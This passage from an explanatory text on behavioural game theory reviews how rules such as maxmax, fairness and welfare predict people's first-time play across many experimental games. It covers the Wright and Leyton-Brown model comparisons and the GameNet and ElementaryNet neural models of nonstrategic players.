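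Some versions of team reasoning come closer to the welfare rule. Faillo and colleagues consider a naive team reasoner, who aims for any outcome that would be best if the players reached it and ignores the difficulty of coordinating on it. If the team's aim is to maximize the total payoff, this player follows the welfare rule. A mixture of naive players and sophisticated ones who allow for them could fit the main patterns in the Trento data. But it would not explain why focal points work less well when interests conflict, because a player who can use the Sears Tower as a meeting point when payoffs are equal should also be able to use it when they differ by a few cents.

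Team reasoning also leaves open what the team wants. Bacharach thought that a team would at least prefer any Pareto improvement, and Sugden has relied on mutual benefit. Neither criterion requires a team to prefer payoffs of 0 and 13 to payoffs of 5 and 5, as a welfare player would.

A welfare player applies the rule to everyone, whereas most team reasoning theorists think people reason as a team only when they identify with the group. This condition could explain why conflicts of interest are so damaging to coordination, since they may stop players from seeing themselves as a group. It also makes the theory hard to refute unless someone specifies in advance in which games players won't identify with the group.

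Faillo and colleagues predicted that people would be more likely to reason as a team when the team's best option pays both players equally, and less likely when both alternatives would pay at least as well if the players could reach them. In ten comparisons between pairs of games, the share of people choosing the team's best option changed in the predicted direction every time, and nine of the changes were statistically significant.

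## How well the rules predict play across many games

Experimenters designed the games in Trento, Nottingham and Santa Barbara to bring out particular motives. To test whether equality matters, for example, an experimenter will choose payoffs that let it affect how people play. Such experiments can show that a motive exists, but not how much of first-time play it explains. Another kind of test uses a large pool of games that others designed for various purposes. Researchers fit a model's rules to most of the games, then use the model to predict what people did in the rest.

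Wright and Leyton-Brown ran this test on the six rules defined earlier: maxmax, maxmin, minimax regret, max symmetric, welfare and fairness. In their model, level-0 players follow a weighted mixture of the rules, and higher-level players respond to lower-level ones with some noise. A rule can therefore affect the forecast even for people who reason strategically.

### Ten experiments on one scale

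The 142 games in the pool come from ten experiments that paid very different amounts. A point was worth 1 cent in Goeree and Holt's games and 10 cents in eight games by Cooper and Van Huyck. In five other experiments, a point was a 1% chance of winning a small prize. In the 18 games of Costa-Gomes and colleagues, only one of which counted for payment, a point was worth 2.2 cents on average. Wright and Leyton-Brown converted every payoff to its average value in cents because the precision λ of a noisy response depends on the units.

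The conversion multiplies both players' payoffs by the same number, so it never changes which outcome has the largest sum or the smallest gap. In lottery experiments, though, equal converted payoffs can still lead to unequal winnings. If two players get 50 points each, they have equal chances of a prize, but one may win it while the other gets nothing.

A model's score is the probability it assigns to the choices people made. Suppose a model gives High a probability of 0.8 for each person, and two people choose High and a third chooses Low. The model's score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128. Predicting by coin toss would score 0.125, so the model's error on the third person nearly cancels its gains on the first two.

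Wright and Leyton-Brown fitted each model to nine tenths of the games and tested it on the remaining tenth, repeating this until they had tested it on every tenth. They did this for ten random divisions of the games. In a 2014 version of the study, they held back individual choices instead of whole games, which is an easier test because a model can learn from some people's choices what others do in the same game.

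### The four rules that forecast best

Wright and Leyton-Brown tested all 63 combinations of six rules in all-or-nothing form. A rule that recommended two actions split its weight between them, and a rule that favoured no action in a game dropped out of the mixture for that game. The best single rule was max symmetric, and the best pair was max symmetric and fairness. The best combination overall was maxmax, maxmin, fairness and max symmetric. Adding welfare, minimax regret or both to it made the forecasts worse.

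Replacing a random level-0 with a better description of level-0 players made each actual choice, on average, at most a little over 2% more probable under the models. Wright and Leyton-Brown call the improvement dramatic, and it looks large in their units because the score multiplies across all the choices. On a tenth of the data, which is nearly 1,400 choices, the scores they plot for these models lie between 10^108 and 10^122 times the score of random guessing. Per choice, that range is from about 20% to about 22% better than guessing.

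Fairness had by far the largest weight of the four rules. Maxmax came second, and max symmetric and maxmin had small, nearly equal weights. Nearly half the total weight went to random choice.

Even that understates how random the level-0 players are, because every action gets the random-choice weight. Take some invented numbers that roughly match the estimates: 0.45 for random choice, 0.30 for fairness, 0.15 for maxmax and 0.05 each for the other two. In the three-by-three game, max symmetric drops out, and the scores are:

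| Action | Random choice | Rules that recommend it | Score | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0.45 | Maxmax 0.15, maxmin 0.05 | 0.65 | 35% |
| M | 0.45 | Fairness 0.30 | 0.75 | 41% |
| D | 0.45 | None | 0.45 | 24% |

Random choice supplies 1.35 of the total score of 1.85, or 73%, and fairness, the rule with the most weight, supplies 16%. Wright and Leyton-Brown estimate that 37% of players are at level 0 in this model, so fairness would directly account for only about 6% of all choices in the game.

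The fairness rule also affects the higher levels, where it can make unequal outcomes more likely. A Column player who follows the rule plays L, hoping for 5 each. With the same invented weights, a level-0 Column plays L 49% of the time. A level-1 Row who expects this earns an average of 6.2 from U, 4.4 from M and 2.6 from D. The more often Column plays L in the hope of an equal outcome, the more Row gains by playing U, which gives Row 9 and Column 2 when Column plays L.

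Max symmetric was the best single rule, although fairness carries more weight. Wright and Leyton-Brown suggest this is because fairness predicts better where it applies but applies in fewer games, at most the 51 that are not symmetric.

Those 51 games are a narrow base for estimating the weight on fairness. Forty of them come from just three experiments, and Cooper and Van Huyck's eight games alone supplied 2,992 choices, or 374 per game, compared with 40 per game in the oldest experiment in the pool. Fitting a model to maximise the probability of all the choices gives more influence to games with more choices, so the fairness weight may depend heavily on these eight.

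### Why the welfare rule drops out

As Wright and Leyton-Brown added rules, forecasts kept improving for the games used in fitting but got worse for unseen games after the fourth rule. They conclude that the extra rules made the model *overfit*, or match accidents in the data that did not recur in other games. Welfare was still a better fifth rule than minimax regret.

Overlap with the other rules probably explains part of this. Welfare and max symmetric, for example, agree in both Hi-Lo and the Prisoner's Dilemma used throughout. Shifting weight between these two rules doesn't change a model's forecast for such games, so only games where the rules disagree can show whether including welfare improves the forecasts. If welfare predicts no better than the other rules in those games, the model is better without it, even if many people do look for the largest total.

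In symmetric games, the welfare rule and the max symmetric rule make different predictions when the largest total payoff comes from the players choosing different actions. The max symmetric rule may predict play better in those games, as it did among people who played only one of Gächter and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemmas.

Wright and Leyton-Brown also used a program to search a much wider set of models, with graded rules and other ways of combining rules. The program evaluated 1,766 models on two random divisions of the data. On the first division, the best model it found included the all-or-nothing welfare rule and a graded fairness rule. On the second, the best model had the all-or-nothing fairness rule and no welfare rule. The choice between welfare and fairness evidently depended partly on which games were in which set.

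They then built a model by hand from the four rules and their graded versions. It had no welfare rule, yet it predicted play better than the program's best model on the first division and equally well on the second. So a welfare rule is not needed to predict play in these games, though two divisions are too few to measure how reliable the differences are.

### Graded rules and the number of nonstrategic players

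This eight-part mixture predicted play better than the four rules alone. Graded maxmax and graded maxmin had the largest weights, and the weight on random choice fell almost to zero. Some choices that had looked random therefore seem to come from people who are drawn to an action with a high best or worst payoff even when another action scores slightly higher.

The data were not enough to estimate the weight of graded fairness precisely, and leaving it out made no significant difference to the forecasts. People may notice that an outcome is equal without paying much attention to how unequal the others are.

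A more mundane explanation comes from the formula. The linear mixture scores a gap of x as 1/x, so gaps of 1, 2 and 4 give three actions 57%, 29% and 14% of the rule's weight. But as the smallest gap approaches 0, its action takes nearly all the weight, and the graded rule approaches the all-or-nothing one. In games with one perfectly equal outcome, no data could distinguish the two rules.

The richer the description of level-0 players, the more of them Wright and Leyton-Brown found. The table gives their median estimates for level 0. The other two columns follow from the Poisson distribution that their model assumes:

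| Level-0 players follow | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 32% | 36% | 32% |
| Four rules | 37% | 37% | 26% |
| Four rules and their graded versions | 58% | 32% | 10% |

Part of the rise from 32% to 58% comes from relabeling similar behavior. A level-1 player who expects random play compares the average payoffs of the available actions. When the opponent has two actions, each average is halfway between the action's best and worst payoffs, so a level-0 player who gives similar weight to graded maxmax and graded maxmin will behave in much the same way.

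The earlier test for strategic play also groups these two people together as nonstrategic, because neither responds to the opponent's payoffs. By that test, 32% + 36% = 68% of players are nonstrategic in the model with random level-0 players. In the eight-part model, level-1 players do respond to the opponent's payoffs, so only the 58% at level 0 are nonstrategic. Under both models, most people in the pool did not reason about what the opponent wanted.

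Wright and Leyton-Brown chose the four rules for their performance in a cognitive hierarchy model with noisy responses. The same rules improved the predictions of Camerer and colleagues' plain cognitive hierarchy and a level-k model even more. These two models predicted much worse than the noisy hierarchy when level-0 players chose at random, but the three were much closer in accuracy when level-0 players used the rules.

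### Observing level-0 play more directly

The accuracy of an estimated share of level-0 players depends on the model used to estimate it, so some experimenters have tried to observe people before they start to reason about others. Wright and Leyton-Brown describe two such attempts, both using the number-guessing contest, that produced conflicting results.

In 2010 Marina Agranov, Andrew Caplin and Chloe Tergiman stopped the clock at a random moment, which gave people an incentive to choose a number quickly and then revise it. If the first numbers show level-0 play, that play did not differ significantly from random choice. Konrad Burchardi and Stefan Penczynski (2014) had people play in teams of two. Each person sent their teammate one message arguing for a number, and the team's answer was drawn at random from the two members' final choices. The starting point in these messages differed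 significantly from random choice. Higher-level players' beliefs about level-0 play were also very close to what the actual level-0 players proposed.

Neither result tests the welfare or fairness rule well. The contest has a fixed prize, so the total payoff is the same whatever anyone picks. If ties share the prize, players who all pick the same number get equal shares, whatever the number is. Both rules therefore recommend every number, and we couldn't distinguish a person following either rule from one choosing at random.

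Other researchers have picked a level-0 action by hand to suit a particular game. Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein used a game in which people receive whatever sum they request, plus a large bonus for requesting exactly one shekel less than the other player. They took the highest possible request as the level-0 action. Maxmax recommends the request just below it. Maxmin recommends the highest request, because that guarantees the most money, so a general rule can sometimes replace an assumption made for one game.

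Rules about payoffs can't cover everything that draws people to an action. Shaun Hargreaves Heap, David Rojo Arjona and Robert Sugden (2014) compared a game in which players want to match, one in which they want to differ, and one in which one player hides and the other seeks. Within each game, the payoffs were symmetric across actions, so a level-0 rule based on payoffs would have to predict the same level-0 behaviour in all three. The results were inconsistent with the joint assumption that both this behaviour and the mix of reasoning levels stay the same across the games. Either the labels on the actions affected people's starting point, or people reasoned to different depths in different games.

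### Working out what people value

*Non-strategic Econometrics (for Initial Play)*, by Daniel Chui, Jason Hartline and James Wright, uses the rules for a different purpose, to estimate how much players value outcomes. An economist often sees what people choose without knowing what the outcomes are worth to them. Suppose an outcome gives a player 3 units of some good and $20. The outcome is worth $50 if the player values each unit at $10, and $80 if the player values each unit at $20. With a model of how payoffs lead to choices, the economist can look for the value per unit that best explains the choices.

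Random level-0 players ignore payoffs, so their choices give no information about this value, whereas every choice by a player who follows maxmax or the welfare rule gives some. Chui and colleagues therefore used a mixture of random choice and four graded rules: maxmax, maxmin, fairness and welfare. These are Wright and Leyton-Brown's best four rules, with welfare in place of max symmetric.

Each rule turns its scores into probabilities with the quantal response formula, and one precision serves all the rules. In the three-by-three game, a precision of 0.5 and equal weights would give:

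| Rule | U | M | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmax | 55% | 12% | 33% |
| Maxmin | 55% | 33% | 12% |
| Welfare | 23% | 14% | 63% |
| Fairness | 15% | 69% | 15% |
| Random choice | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Mixture | 36% | 32% | 31% |

Each rule clearly points to one choice, but the rules' combined predictions look almost random. A group of people who all have sensible reasons for their choices could therefore seem to be choosing at random in a single game. Researchers need many games with different payoffs to distinguish reasoned choices from random ones.

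Online workers played 24 games with three actions each and random payoffs from 0 to 100 points, at 2 cents a point. They saw only the final payoffs. Chui and colleagues then split each payoff into units of a good and a payment, using a value per unit that they chose themselves, and checked how closely each model could recover that value. Since both players' points were worth the same money, the sums and gaps in points matched those in money. These were the average errors for three of the five values they tried:

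| Strategic part | Nonstrategic part | Value 5 | Value 20 | Value 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | None | 1,041% | 64% | 20% |
| Quantal response equilibrium | None | 14% | 11% | 10% |
| Quantal response equilibrium | Random choice | 827% | 37% | 10% |
| Quantal response equilibrium | Rules | 8% | 6% | 7% |
| Noisy cognitive hierarchy | Random choice | 193% | 12% | 8% |
| Noisy cognitive hierarchy | Rules | 6% | 5% | 5% |
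| None | Rules | 13% | 12% | 12% |

Replacing random level-0 players with rule followers reduced the error in every comparison in the table. With the rules included, the two strategic models were almost equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the rules alone. At a value of 20, the rules alone and the hierarchy with random level-0 players were equally accurate, and combining the hierarchy with the rules more than halved the error.

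The experiment provides very little evidence about fairness, because all 24 games were symmetric, and in symmetric games the fairness rule is the same as choosing at random. If the guess of the value is wrong, the reconstructed payoffs may not be symmetric, so the rule can still affect the estimate. The improvement in the forecasts must come mainly from maxmax, maxmin and welfare. Chui and colleagues left out the max symmetric rule, which would have applied in every game, so the results don't show whether welfare is better than max symmetric.

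Each person also played against the previous participant's recorded actions. Anyone who thought about this might have doubted that their choice could still change the other person's pay, and so cared less about the total of the payoffs and the gap between them.

### Letting a neural network find the rule

All these models depend on researchers thinking of the right rules. In 2016 Jason Hartford, Wright and Leyton-Brown tried to avoid this with GameNet, a neural network that learns the level-0 behaviour from data and adds layers of strategic reasoning on top. GameNet predicted far better than a noisy hierarchy with random level-0 players. Strangely, it did best with no strategic layers, which seemed to imply that nobody reasons about others.

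D'Eon and colleagues trace this to the flaw mentioned earlier, that GameNet's level-0 part can itself respond to a maxmax opponent. In the three-by-three game, it would work like this:

1. Find the best payoff that Column could get from each action: 8 from L, 6 from C and 7 from R.
2. Mark the column with the largest of these, L, with a 1 and the other columns with a 0.
3. Replace Row's payoffs in the unmarked columns with 0, which leaves 9, 5 and 1 in column L.
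4. Turn these into probabilities. With a precision of 1, Row plays U 98% of the time.

The network has predicted Column's action from Column's payoffs and responded to it, which a level-0 player should not do. It can do this because it receives the two players' payoffs separately.

D'Eon and colleagues' replacement, ElementaryNet, first combines the two payoffs in each cell into one number, which, by the separation theorem, prevents it from reasoning strategically. They used data on 26,553 choices in 366 games, adding games from Fudenberg and Liang and from Chui and colleagues to the ten older experiments. They trained the models on 60% of the games, chose between versions of each model on another 20% and tested them on the remaining 20%, repeating this with 50 random divisions. They measured error as the squared difference between the predicted and actual shares of each action.

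ElementaryNet predicted play as well as GameNet when it had a strategic layer, but without one it predicted significantly worse than even the hierarchy with random level-0 players. GameNet's success without strategic layers was therefore not evidence that people don't reason about each other.

Versions with one level above level 0 predicted play as well as versions with many, and all of them put more than 70% of players at level 0. The hierarchy with random level-0 players put only 33% there. But a Poisson distribution with 33% at level 0 has another 37% at level 1, and those players also ignore the opponent's payoffs. Together these levels hold 70% of players, so the two models' estimates of how many people reason strategically are closer than they first appear.

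They differ on what the other people do. D'Eon and colleagues tried three ways of combining the payoffs in a cell:

| What the level-0 network can see | How well the whole model predicted |
|---|---|
| Own payoff only | Much worse than the best model, and closer to random level-0 players |
| Own payoff, other's payoff, sum and difference, each in a separate network | Much better than own payoff only |
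| One weighted sum of the two payoffs, with weights learned from data | Best |

So a good model of nonstrategic play has to use the other player's payoffs. Maxmax, maxmin and minimax regret are not enough to explain such play, and neither is any more sophisticated rule that uses only a player's own payoffs.

The result gives less support to the welfare and fairness rules themselves. D'Eon and colleagues tested the other player's payoff, the sum and the difference together, so the comparison doesn't show which of them helped. They also kept the sign of the difference (own payoff minus the other's), so a network can learn to favor a big lead just as easily as a small gap.

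The learned version can express degrees of concern that the four fixed formulas can't. It scores an outcome as

own payoff + r × other's payoff

up to a change of scale. With r = 1 this is the sum, with r = 0 the player's own payoff, and with r = −1 the player's lead. Values in between describe someone who cares about the other player, but less than about themselves. In the three-by-three game, a player who looks for the best cell switches from U to D once r rises above one third. The conference paper does not give the fitted weights, so it leaves open whether the typical value of r is close to a welfare player's, close to 0 or even negative.

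The ranking of the learned and fixed formulas also changed between versions of the paper. In the March 2025 preprint, d'Eon, Murad and colleagues (2025) reported that restricting the network to ingredients from earlier research did not reduce its accuracy. In the August revision, the fixed formulas predicted better than the learned ones, but in the version published in 2026, the learned formulas predicted better. The ranking is therefore weak evidence for preferring either kind.

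Both were trained on payoffs that d'Eon and colleagues had rescaled in each game to an average of 0 and a variance of 1. If both players' payoffs are rescaled by the same calculation, the rankings of outcomes by sum and by gap stay the same. Rescaling each player's payoffs separately could remove gaps between them. In the Pizza Night game, for example, it would turn the payoffs of 13 and 8 for meeting into 1 for each player.

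Even the shared calculation removes the size of the stakes, so a game played for pennies becomes identical to the same game played for hundreds of dollars. Wright and Leyton-Brown's conversion to cents keeps that information.

### How this fits with the success of level-1

A level-1 player who expects random play looks only at their own payoffs. The success of level-1 in Fudenberg and Liang's laboratory games therefore seems hard to reconcile with the results for ElementaryNet, which did much worse when its level-0 players could see only their own payoffs.

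The two studies measure accuracy differently. Suppose 55% of people choose U, 40% choose M and 5% choose D. A model that predicts U for everyone gets a perfect score under Fudenberg and Liang's measure, because U is the most common action. Its error under d'Eon and colleagues' measure is 0.45² + 0.40² + 0.05² = 0.365, worse than the 0.13 of a model that gives each action equal probability. A fairness rule that explains why so many people choose M would improve the second score without changing the first.

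How well a rule predicts play also depends on the games chosen. In the games that Fudenberg and Liang generated so that level-1 would predict poorly, an equilibrium that was good for both players predicted better. To find such an equilibrium, a player has to look at the other player's payoffs. But its total payoff is often large too, so the welfare rule, team reasoning or ordinary strategic thinking could explain the result.

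Some of the extra noise that Zhu and colleagues found in difficult games may also come from people falling back on simple rules, which their model did not include. D'Eon and colleagues propose using ElementaryNet's level-0 players as the base of Zhu and colleagues' strategic model. If the estimated noise then fell most in the difficult games, that would suggest that people in those games were following rules and not just making mistakes.
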